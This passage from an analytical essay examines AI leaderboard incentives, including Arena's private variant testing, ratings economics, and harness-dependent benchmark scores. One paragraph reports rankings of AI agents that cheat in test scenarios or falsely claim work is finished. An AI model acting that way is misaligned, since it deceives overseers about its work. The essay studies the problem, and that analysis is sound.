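When the variants differ more, the lead is larger and a smaller share of it comes from luck. Singh and colleagues call the whole lead a bias and note that it does not disappear however many votes Arena collects. LMArena had the better argument on this point. The part of the lead that remains reflects a real preference among voters, and if the developer releases the winning variant, only the part due to luck inflates the score of the model that people can use.

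If the developer releases a different variant from the one ranked, though, the whole 42-point lead is misleading. This happened with Llama 4, and Meta could have caused the same confusion with a single private variant. A check that the ranked and released models were identical would have prevented it, but a limit of three variants would not have.

A real advantage with Arena's voters also does not prove that a model is better at anything else. Willison (2025) suspected in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that voters favour bulleted lists and answers of a particular length. A developer that tests 27 variants can find the one that best suits those tastes.

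Fresh votes correct luck more slowly than Arena's reply implied. Before the dispute, Arena would announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, including those from its private test. If Arena pools the votes from before and after release, the share of the lucky part that remains is roughly

test votes / (test votes + fresh votes)

If Arena keeps a model's 3,000 test votes, 60% of the original 13-point error remains after 2,000 fresh votes, or about 8 points. After 12,000 fresh votes, a fifth remains. The top five models had between about 3,300 and 14,800 votes each in a leaderboard snapshot that Willison published on 17 April 2025. If Arena instead dropped the test votes and counted only fresh ones, luck in the test votes would not affect the new score.

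### Which promises Arena kept

In its reply, LMArena promised to say openly that any developer may test several variants, and to mark retired models clearly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

Arena's rules as of October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, permit testing several variants and mention a public list of retired models. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena also introduced the label, called "preliminary", on 18 September 2025, more than four months after promising it.

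The label is broader than the one Arena promised, because it applies to any model that went through an anonymous test, whether its developer tried two variants or 27. But it now stays until a model has "enough fresh votes" rather than 2,000, so outsiders can't check whether Arena removed it too early. The label also doesn't show how many variants the developer tested. The rules don't specify whether Arena discards the earlier votes. It can do so, since in July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since the start of that month.

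Developers must confirm in writing that an early-access model is identical to the one they will release. This rule directly addresses the Llama 4 problem, but it still relies on the developer's word.

Arena adopted much less of what its critics had asked for:

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant | Not adopted. Results stay private, and a developer may withdraw a variant during the test |
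| Cap the number of private variants | Not adopted. The only limit is Arena's capacity |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model because a newer version exists or cheaper rivals are better, among other reasons |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty | Partly adopted. Public models usually have equal chances, but Arena can adjust them |
| List every model it removes | Adopted for models retired from battles |

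Arena also says it reweights the votes so that unequal sampling does not bias the scores. Reweighting protects the ranking but doesn't change how much data each developer receives. In April 2026, Arena's rules listed extra battles for new and leading models as an example of a sampling adjustment. The October version omits this example, but Arena keeps the same discretion.

Arena has made other improvements since the dispute. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It now shows the range of ranks that each model could plausibly hold, which makes small leads look less impressive. These measures improve accuracy for everyone without restricting any developer's testing.

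The pattern fits Barnett's prediction that an established certifier will correct the fault that came to light and keep most of its customers. It fits the detection view poorly, since Arena could publish the number of variants at any time. The practice cannot have begun as a way to please paying customers. When LMSYS published its policy in 2024, the site ran on donated money, cloud computing and model credits, and Arena had no paid product until September 2025, five months after the dispute. Income from developers may be a reason to keep the practice now, but a simpler reason is that visitors enjoy trying models before anyone else. Arena still advertises the code-named models as early access, and a strict limit on private tests could drive away voters as well as lose developers' goodwill.

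### What readers and developers did next

Some expert readers lost trust in Arena. Willison called its statement on Llama 4 a "pseudo-apology" and was disappointed that Arena's first answer to the researchers avoided the issue of selective publication. He asked for a footnote beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer had tried and the scores of the rejected ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had already become suspicious when a Gemini model led the ranking by a wide margin but did worse in his own use. He suggested the rankings of OpenRouter, a service businesses use to send requests to many models, as an alternative. OpenRouter's customers pay for what they use, so they have a reason to choose well, but Willison noted that one very large customer could shift the rankings.

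But readers could doubt Arena and still follow it. On 17 April 2025, nine days after Arena's statement, Willison still reported where Google's newest model stood on the leaderboard. There is less evidence about the wider press. In August 2026, Branford and Kraft wrote that growing awareness of the flaws in benchmarks generally did not seem to have made them less important, which they attributed partly to the lack of a better alternative.

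The voting figures show one faint sign of a reaction, a possible slowdown after the dispute. Arena had collected 800,000 votes by the time of its 2024 policy and more than three million by April 2025, according to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*. Contrary Research gives a total of more than 3.5 million for September 2025. Taken literally, these totals imply about 170,000 votes a month before the dispute and about 100,000 a month in the months after it. But they are rounded and may not count the same things. Any slowdown was temporary, since Arena reported 82 million votes by June 2026, though that total is so much larger that it probably includes other kinds of vote.

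Developers did not leave either. Arena's log lists new models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and many Chinese companies throughout 2026. Meta, which the Llama 4 affair embarrassed most, had its Muse Wonder Full model on two of the leaderboards that October. In November, Arena listed the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* show. The log lists no new Cohere model between August 2025 and late October 2026, but it covers only notable updates, so this doesn't prove that Cohere stayed away. If it did, it would have been protesting as a competitor rather than as a misled reader.

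The dispute did not deter investors or customers. Arena announced its first $100 million of funding within weeks of it, and by June 2026 its sales were running at $100 million a year. If readers had punished Arena as severely as Strausz's model assumes, it could hardly have built a business so quickly on the same voters and ranking.

### Why Arena kept growing

One explanation is that most readers did not care. The timing gives this some support, because the first funding round came four months before the "preliminary" label and before Arena had changed much else. But investors are not ordinary readers, and they may have agreed to the terms before April. Readers who use the leaderboard only to make a shortlist would also have little reason to care, because an error of 13 points rarely turns a poor model into a leading one.

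It is also possible that Arena's reforms satisfied people. They dealt with the most obvious deception, in which the public could not get the model that had earned the rank, and this gave readers who cared mainly about that a reason to come back. But Arena still doesn't publish the number of variants, as Willison had asked, so readers who wanted that had no such reason. The label arrived two days after Arena's paid product, so the timing of later sales cannot show whether customers would have bought as much without the label.

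Another possibility is that Arena's customers pay for analysis and care little about how the public ranking works. A lab that buys detailed feedback on an unreleased model already knows how many variants it has tested. This is probably the main reason Arena's revenue is weak evidence that readers trust the leaderboard. But at least some customers apparently watch their public rank. When Arena changed how it scores AI agents in September and October 2026, it wrote in its changelog that it wanted "our customers" as well as the community to understand the effect on the leaderboard.

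Readers may also have blamed Meta instead of Arena. Critics widely called Llama 4 a flop, and according to LeCun, Meta's chief executive lost confidence in the people responsible because of the affair. Arena could say that Meta had misread its rules. A certifier that sold a false score would have no such excuse, so Arena's experience is a poor guide to what would happen after outright fraud. It does suggest that a platform that tolerates gaming can lose little from exposure when it can point to a developer's misconduct and tighten one rule.

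These explanations could all be true, and the whole AI market was growing fast. Arena might have grown even faster without the dispute. A fairer test would compare its growth with that of a similar platform without a scandal over the same months, but no rival had a comparable number of voters in 2025. Scale's voting site, the nearest equivalent, didn't open until that September.

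## Does competition between evaluators raise or lower standards?

When critics attacked Arena's ranking in 2025, no rival had enough voters to replace it. A strong competitor might have made Arena stricter, because a rival knows where to look for inflated scores and can win readers by exposing them. But evaluators also compete for developers. A developer that dislikes its score can pay a more lenient platform instead, or quote that platform in its advertising. Competition should therefore raise standards when an evaluator's success depends on readers and lower them when it depends on developers.

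Several economic models give reasons to expect competition to lower standards. In Strausz's model, certifiers that share a market each have less future income to lose. Lo (2012) argues in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries* that competition reduces the value of a good reputation but not the short-term gain from lying. Bolton and colleagues find that a second rating agency can do harm even if both agencies tell the truth.

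### How two honest agencies can mislead investors

In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer dealing with one rating agency can refuse a rating it dislikes, and investors then see no rating. With two agencies, the issuer can also publish one rating and hide the other.

Take the earlier example, in which half of all investments are bad and a test is right 90% of the time. If two agencies test every investment independently and report honestly, the results are:

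| What the agencies find | Share of investments | What the issuer publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 41% | Both ratings |
| One good, one bad | 18% | The good rating |
| Both bad | 41% | Nothing |

A single honest agency would rate 50% of investments good, but with two honest agencies, 59% would have at least one good rating.

The harm comes from the 18% of investments on which the agencies disagree. Sophisticated investors notice the missing rating, infer that it was bad, and value a unit at 75, as if nobody had tested it. Trusting investors see one good rating and value a unit at 95. If 60% of investors are trusting, the issuer charges 95, because selling two units to each trusting investor earns an average of 114 per investor, while selling one unit to everyone earns only 75. Trusting investors overpay, and sophisticated investors buy nothing, although they would have bought at a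 fair price.

A single honest agency avoids this problem because its good rating is the only evidence available. Bolton and colleagues conclude that one honest agency serves the market better than two, unless few investors are trusting.

Adding a second agency may not make dishonest agencies honest either. In the example, a second good rating raises a trusting investor's valuation only from 95 to 99.4. A false second rating is therefore worth about 5 to the issuer, compared with 39 for a false rating when there is only one agency. Each agency gains less from lying, but it also has less future business to protect. In the two-period version of the model, these effects cancel out, so agencies start to inflate ratings at the same point whether there are one or two.

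Competition between credit rating agencies helps if it replaces one dishonest agency with two honest ones. Bolton and colleagues find that this can happen only when few investors take ratings at face value.

### Shopping for the best score

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, show that published ratings can be too high even if no agency has a motive to inflate them. In their model, each agency gives an honest estimate of what an asset will pay, with some random error. The issuer sees the ratings privately and decides which to publish. Investors will pay more if publishing both ratings makes them more certain about the asset, but hiding the lower rating makes the asset look better. The issuer gains more from hiding it when the ratings are further apart.

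The size of the bias depends on how hard the product is to rate and how many raters the seller can try. The figures below assume the raters' errors are independent. The middle column uses the test that is right 90% of the time. The last column is for continuous scores with normally distributed errors, where σ is the typical error in one score.

| Raters the seller can try | Chance that a bad product gets at least one good rating | Average excess of the highest score |
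|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 27% | 0.85σ |
| 5 | 41% | 1.16σ |
| 10 | 65% | 1.54σ |

Honest raters give a simple product nearly the same rating, so even ten of them introduce little bias, but they can differ widely on a complex one. Skreta and Veldkamp say that an issuer may make its product more complex to get a wider choice of ratings. They conclude that more agencies would make the bias worse.

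The result depends on investors failing to account for hidden ratings. If investors treated every missing rating as bad news, issuers would have to publish all their ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that investors had some excuse before the financial crisis, because their experience with simple bonds had taught them to trust ratings. Yearly sales of collateralised debt obligations then rose from under $10 billion in 2000 to nearly $200 billion in 2006, before investors had a long record of how they performed. Readers of AI scores face a similar change as evaluators move from multiple-choice questions to long tasks for agents, where scores can depend heavily on the test software.

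### Accuracy for readers, leniency for clients

An evaluator may want its readers to consider it strict while its clients consider it lenient. Frenkel (2015), in *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation*, uses the term "double reputation" for a rating agency's public reputation for credibility among investors and its private one for leniency among issuers. In markets with few issuers, the agency may inflate ratings to build the private reputation. Only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, so an evaluator that depends on their business is in a similar position.

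Bouvard and Levy (2013) explain in *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* why a certifier may prefer to be only moderately accurate, even when its fee doesn't depend on what it finds. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier because its approval is worth more. Sellers of bad products also want credible approval, but they won't apply if they are almost certain to fail. The certifier's income depends on how many sellers apply, so it earns most at an intermediate level of accuracy.

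In this model, the effect of competition depends on how many certifiers a seller can use. Competition encourages accuracy if each seller can use only one. Good sellers then choose the more accurate certifier, and bad sellers have to follow them because buyers would not trust a certificate that good sellers avoid.

If sellers can hold more than one certificate and a second one is cheap, everyone who applies to one certifier also applies to the other. The certifiers then share the same customers, and each has less reason to be accurate. Suppose certifiers earn the most when a bad product has a 30% chance of approval. A single certifier would aim to catch 70% of bad products. Two certifiers that test every product would each aim to catch only about 45%, because a bad product would then pass both tests about 30% of the time (0.55 × 0.55).

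AI developers can report scores from many benchmarks at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, quotes results from at least nine. Bouvard and Levy expect competition to reduce accuracy under these conditions.

### When Fitch challenged Moody's and Standard & Poor's

Corporate bonds also usually carry more than one rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated this market until Fitch expanded, partly through mergers. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's uneven growth across industries to study how Moody's and Standard & Poor's responded between 1995 and 2006.

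The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. After allowing for differences between industries and years, Becker and Milbourn found that a 14-percentage-point rise in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five. When they compared each firm only with itself over time, the figure was about one in nine. Where Fitch's share grew, ratings also explained less of the difference in yields between bonds.

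The ratings also became worse at predicting default. Firms with speculative ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

Rating shopping cannot explain this decline. Moody's and Standard & Poor's rate essentially all publicly issued, taxable corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't keep a poor rating by either agency from being published. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition weakened the agencies' incentive to protect their reputations by reducing their expected profits.

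Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were already deteriorating for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's growth and an industry's borrowing or profits. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that firms there were not harder to assess. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined their result and found that it was sensitive to how researchers controlled for industry characteristics. Becker and Milbourn's study is therefore suggestive evidence that competition lowered standards, and the size of the effect is uncertain.

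Competition has had good effects elsewhere. Becker and Milbourn cite research finding that ratings of insurance companies became more informative after Standard & Poor's entered a market that A.M. Best had dominated. Other work found benefits from competition among stock analysts. Institutional investors pay analysts indirectly for their research, and analysts' short-term forecasts can be checked much sooner than the rating of a corporate bond, which may take 10 or 20 years to mature.

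### When car owners choose their inspector

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to carry them out. The state fixes the price, so garages can't compete by charging less. Many also do repairs, and a driver whose car passes may come back for years of other work. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 to see whether nearby competitors made garages more lenient.

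93% of cars passed. With controls for mileage, age, model and neighbourhood, each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. This small increase means that roughly one more car passes for every hundred that would otherwise fail. Each extra competitor had a smaller effect than the one before, but the effect remained positive up to the sixth.

The 442 stations that test only fleet vehicles, such as those of a city government or a utility, provide a useful comparison. They don't need to attract drivers, and they did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. At ordinary stations, the effect was larger for older models, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and small for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. These patterns make it unlikely that stations with many neighbours simply tested cleaner cars.

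Owners were also 11% less likely to return to a station the following year if it had failed their car. Stations in their first year were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition, probably because they had few regular customers and needed to attract more.

Bouvard and Levy expect competition to improve accuracy when each customer needs only one certificate, as drivers do here. But their argument relies on readers who value a strict certifier's approval more highly. The state accepts a pass from any licensed station, so a clean car gains nothing from a strict test. Readers of AI evaluations might care about accuracy, so the car-testing study is a better guide to what would happen if a government or large buyer accepted a score from any approved evaluator without checking how strict it was.

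### Two scores for the same AI model

AI developers can choose between test set-ups as well as between evaluators. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model has to discover the rules and goals of puzzle games by playing them. The harness, which is the software that connects the model to the test, affects what the model can remember from earlier moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organization's standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it selects.

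OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official harness understated GPT-5.6 Sol's ability. OpenAI's alternative kept the model's earlier reasoning available and condensed long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first under the official harness.

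ARC Prize then published results from both kinds of set-up for OpenAI's next models:

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra advertised the 99.9%, while ARC Prize put the 62.7% at the top of its summary. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's two figures for GPT-6.2 Astra.

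The higher scores are not necessarily gaming. OpenAI's July article describes its changes as settings in its public programming interface, so customers can use them too. For those who do, the adapted score may better show what the model can do. The standard harness is better for comparing developers because it gives every model the same help. A reader who compares GPT-6.2 Astra's adapted score of 100% with another developer's standard score would overestimate OpenAI's lead by up to 30 points.

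ARC Prize limited the damage by publishing both results, and the press noticed the difference. The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the test software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a special set-up. OpenAI could still choose which score to advertise, but it could not hide the other.

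### Two rankings of AI misconduct

Arena and the security startup Gray Swan both publish rankings of misbehaviour by AI agents. Arena's Alignment Index covers several kinds of misconduct, including false claims that work is finished. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios.

The Arena and Gray Swan rankings broadly agree about OpenAI. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models ranked near the top of Arena's preliminary list, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The comparison is rough, because the rankings measure different behaviour and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after Arena's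 list appeared.

Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google and xAI, so readers might suspect it of favouring them. Gray Swan's results make favouritism a less likely explanation for OpenAI's high position. Arena also has investors, who in October included the venture arms of Salesforce and Dell, which both sell AI products. Gray Swan is a commercial company too, and developers of AI agents are natural customers for a security firm. If both evaluators depended on the same developers, their agreement would be weaker evidence against favouritism.

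A second ranking also gives developers another result to advertise. Google could quote Gemini 4 Neon's 8.0% and leave out the 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both figures are public, so this would mislead only readers who don't check the tracker.

### Why voting sites have few rivals

Voters can't easily find a good alternative to Arena. Yupp, founded in 2024, let people use many AI models free and sold AI labs evaluations based on their activity. On 31 March 2026 it announced it was shutting down. IT之家's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币* (2026) reports that Yupp had attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying labs but never found strong enough demand for its product.

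Yupp's failure shows that a large number of users is not enough to support a rival to Arena, which fits Barnett's argument that established certifiers are protected from newcomers. It doesn't show whether Yupp was stricter or more lenient than Arena. A new voting site that depends on a few labs for income would have a reason to be lenient, like the new emissions stations in New York.

A small organisation can write and run a fixed benchmark without a crowd of voters, which makes the market for benchmarks easier to enter. Competition among AI evaluators is therefore likely to be much stronger for benchmarks than for rankings based on votes.

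### Testing a model without the developer's consent

Moody's and Standard & Poor's can rate a corporate bond without the issuer's cooperation because companies publish their accounts. They often can't do this for a structured product, such as a mortgage security, because the issuer can withhold the information they need. This makes it easier for issuers of structured products to shop for ratings.

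Anyone with access to a released AI model can test it and publish the result without the developer's approval, so in this respect the model resembles a corporate bond. An unreleased model is more like a structured product, since only the developer can provide access. Retesting can therefore correct misleading claims only about released models.

AI evaluation is also closer to stock analysis than to bond rating, because retesting takes days rather than years. Competition seems to have helped in stock analysis.

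Still, an outsider may not be able to repeat the original test. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 testing GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness on puzzles that are not fully public.

Developers also control early access to their models. An evaluator may fear losing that access if its results are harsh, so a private reputation for leniency can be valuable even when developers don't pay it.

Becker and Milbourn's study suggests that the quality of Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings fell as Fitch grew, even though issuers could not hide those ratings. Testing models without consent similarly prevents developers from suppressing results, but it doesn't give an evaluator a reason to spend money on accuracy. An evaluator has that reason only if readers will leave when a rival shows that its scores are wrong, and Arena seems to have kept most of its readers after the Llama 4 affair.

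Retesting puts more pressure on developers than on evaluators. A developer that advertises a false score for a released model risks exposure within days, while a voting site with few rivals can survive the same scandal. Competition is more likely to raise standards among fixed benchmarks, because several evaluators can test the same model in the same week, but only if some of them don't rely on developers for income or early access.

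## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

A developer that pays an evaluator can threaten to stop paying. If that threat influences scores, evaluators should give higher scores to developers that pay them than they would if readers, donors or a government paid instead. Simply comparing scores from evaluators with different sources of income can't test this, because those evaluators usually rate different products by different methods. The most informative studies compare two evaluators' ratings of the same product, or change the payment arrangement for only some products.

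### When Standard & Poor's began charging issuers

Standard & Poor's (S&P) began charging bond issuers for ratings in July 1974, four years after Moody's did. During those four years, investors paid for S&P's ratings, while issuers paid for Moody's ratings of the same bonds. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this difference to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

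Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave the same bond a higher rating on average. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. The increase lowered the yield issuers had to offer by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain the change, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

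Jiang and colleagues report that S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds with higher expected fees, where the issuer's business was worth more, or lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain. This pattern suggests that issuers gained bargaining power once they were paying.

However, higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default relative to those of agencies that investors paid. This suggests that the higher ratings contained better information. Both studies found that issuer payment changed the ratings, but they disagree about whether it made them worse.

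### Consulting fees in India

Default records offer a way to settle that question. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses them to study side revenue in India, where a 2010 rule made rating agencies disclose what issuers paid them for services other than ratings. Examples include advice on managing risk and previews of the rating a company would receive after, say, a merger. These services are the closest match in credit rating to a leaderboard's private evaluations for sale.

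Many Indian issuers have ratings from several agencies. Baghai and Becker compared ratings of the same issuer in the same year and found that agencies the issuer paid for other services rated it 0.3 notches higher, on average, than agencies it did not pay for such services. A notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB to BBB+. The difference grew with the amount paid and was particularly large near important thresholds such as BBB−, the lowest rating that Indian mutual funds may hold.

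The paid agencies' clients defaulted more often within a year than other firms with the same rating, and the default rate rose with the fees. This is good evidence that the higher ratings were too generous, because the clients should have defaulted no more often than those other firms if the agencies had just known them better. It is weaker evidence that fees caused the generosity, because an issuer may prefer to buy advice from an agency that already rates it generously. Even then, the agency would be earning extra money for its leniency.

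The agencies sold these services through separate subsidiaries, but that safeguard evidently did not prevent the pattern. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Baghai and Becker cite a small American study that found no statistical link between a bond's rating and the fee its issuer paid, although the estimates were imprecise.

Previewing a rating can also make it harder for an agency to change that rating later. In 2001, the year before Fitch began selling previews, its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, warned that once an agency has guaranteed a top rating, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards".

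A private test on Arena also previews a public score, but voters determine the final score, so nobody at Arena has to keep an earlier promise. A rating committee can use its judgement to raise one issuer's rating by a notch, whereas Arena's staff have discretion mainly over the rules, such as how many variants a developer may test and when to retire a model. If developers' payments influence Arena, they are more likely to affect those rules than the votes for a particular customer. The size of the Indian effect therefore can't be used to estimate the effect at Arena.

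### Owners with a stake in the rated firms

An evaluator's shareholders can also give it a financial tie to the firms it rates. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) studied Moody's after it became a listed company in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of Moody's, and both also owned shares in companies whose bonds it rated.

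Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies that were important holdings of these two investors. The difference was larger where the investor's holding was bigger or older. Kedia and colleagues found that neither issuer characteristics nor better information at Moody's explained the difference. This doesn't show that either investor asked for favourable ratings, because analysts could find out who owned Moody's and favour those owners' holdings without being told to.

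Some AI evaluators have similar financial ties to developers, such as Meta's stake in Scale AI. A venture firm may also own shares in both an evaluation platform and a leading developer, and the developer is usually worth far more.

An investor who owns part of both an evaluation platform and an AI developer could profit from an inflated rank, no matter who pays for the evaluations. Suppose the investor owns 5% of a platform worth $3.1 billion and 1% of a developer worth $500 billion. If an inflated rank raised the developer's value by 1%, the investor would gain $50 million. Its stake in the platform is worth $155 million, so it would still profit overall unless the resulting scandal destroyed about a third of the platform's value.

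### The Gujarat audit experiment

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with environmental audits in Gujarat, India. Factories there with high pollution potential must submit an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Auditors may not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator can disqualify those who file false reports.

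These safeguards did not work well. Auditors and plants told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors were not taking them all.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state regulator in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes for them:

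- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the average of about 24,000 that plants paid under the old system.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
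- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

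Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false figure would pass without looking suspiciously good.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
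| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did not do this by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at one under the old. These firms could measure pollution accurately all along, so lack of skill was not the main obstacle to accurate reporting.

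About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator was most likely to act on honest reports about the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit.

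More frequent checks did not have the same effect. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a parallel trial in which government inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year. Inspectors cited more plants for violations, but the preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution.

### Which part of the package worked?

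The Gujarat researchers made all the changes to payment and selection together, so the experiment can't show how much central payment achieved by itself or prove that pooled funding makes evaluators honest.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the higher fee, the checks and the random assignment depended on one another. An auditor who received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the money and carry on as before. With checks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win clients. And even with random assignment, the old fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

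The evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and back-checks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to its earlier trend, while plants under the old system had no such jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after a recent surprise back-check. Neither finding comes from random assignment, but both suggest that checks and rewards for accuracy mattered as well as the source of the money.

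The experiment also bears on the objection that evaluators on a flat fee will do as little as possible. The researchers estimate that proper measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping them, while the new system raised average pay by only 21,000. An auditor could have made more money by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings. Reporting nevertheless improved in the first year, when pay was flat, presumably because auditors expected the back-checks to affect their future work. The jump in the second year suggests that flat pay had left some room for improvement.

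Paying auditors for accuracy also made false reports more expensive to buy, because a plant would have to compensate the auditor for the risk of losing pay. An auditor who fell from the most accurate half to the least accurate quarter would lose 17,500 rupees per audit, or 175,000 across ten plants.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They caution that two years is a short trial and that the staff who did back-checks might eventually collude with auditors.

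### Back-checks for AI scores

An AI leaderboard scores many developers at once, so it has no direct equivalent to assigning each plant an auditor. The closest would be for a buyer or regulator to name the test in advance, so that developers couldn't choose whichever platform gave them the best result. Gujarat's plants were also legally required to submit audits, whereas an AI developer can usually decline a private evaluation.

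Back-checks would be easier to copy. An independent body could rerun a random sample of benchmark scores on the model versions that customers can use. For a voting site, it could collect new votes from a separate group of people. New votes on the public version of Maverick would have exposed the Llama 4 problem quickly.

Smaller distortions are harder to find. For example, luck can add about 13 points to the score of the best of 27 identical variants. A repeat with 3,000 votes has a typical error of about 6 points, so a single back-check could barely distinguish that excess from chance, but the average result for ten such models would show it clearly. The Gujarat scheme also judged auditors on an average of many readings and did not punish them for one discrepancy.

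The platform should not choose which scores the outside body repeats, because it could pick those it expected to pass. Someone also has to pay for the repeats, and if the platform hired the outside body, that body would face the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat's old system.

### A simulated evaluator that charges for submissions

No comparable experiment exists for AI leaderboards, but Dave and colleagues tried a commercial evaluator in their simulated market. Developers paid it a small fee from their research budgets for each trial submission. They could make up to ten in each monthly round, and only the best score counted. Paying developers also received early information about what new benchmarks rewarded. Some had extra money from a parent company to spend on submissions.

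The researchers ran two pairs of simulations in which language models made the main decisions, and included the commercial evaluator in only one run of each pair. The commercial evaluator widened the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. Both changes are small on a scale where most of the developers' abilities start between 0.25 and 0.55.

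The market also became slightly less concentrated in both pairs. In a separate set of 30 runs that used fixed rules instead of language models, it became slightly more concentrated, but that result could easily be due to chance. Dave and colleagues consider neither effect established.

Two pairs of runs can suggest the direction of an effect, but they are too few to estimate its size. The wider gap is also almost built into the design, because keeping the best of several noisy scores raises the published score whatever the evaluator's motives. The researchers imposed the commercial rules, so the simulated evaluator never had to decide whether to tolerate gaming. The simulation illustrates what such rules might do, but it is not evidence that being paid by developers leads an evaluator to adopt them.

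### Changing the terms on which developers pay

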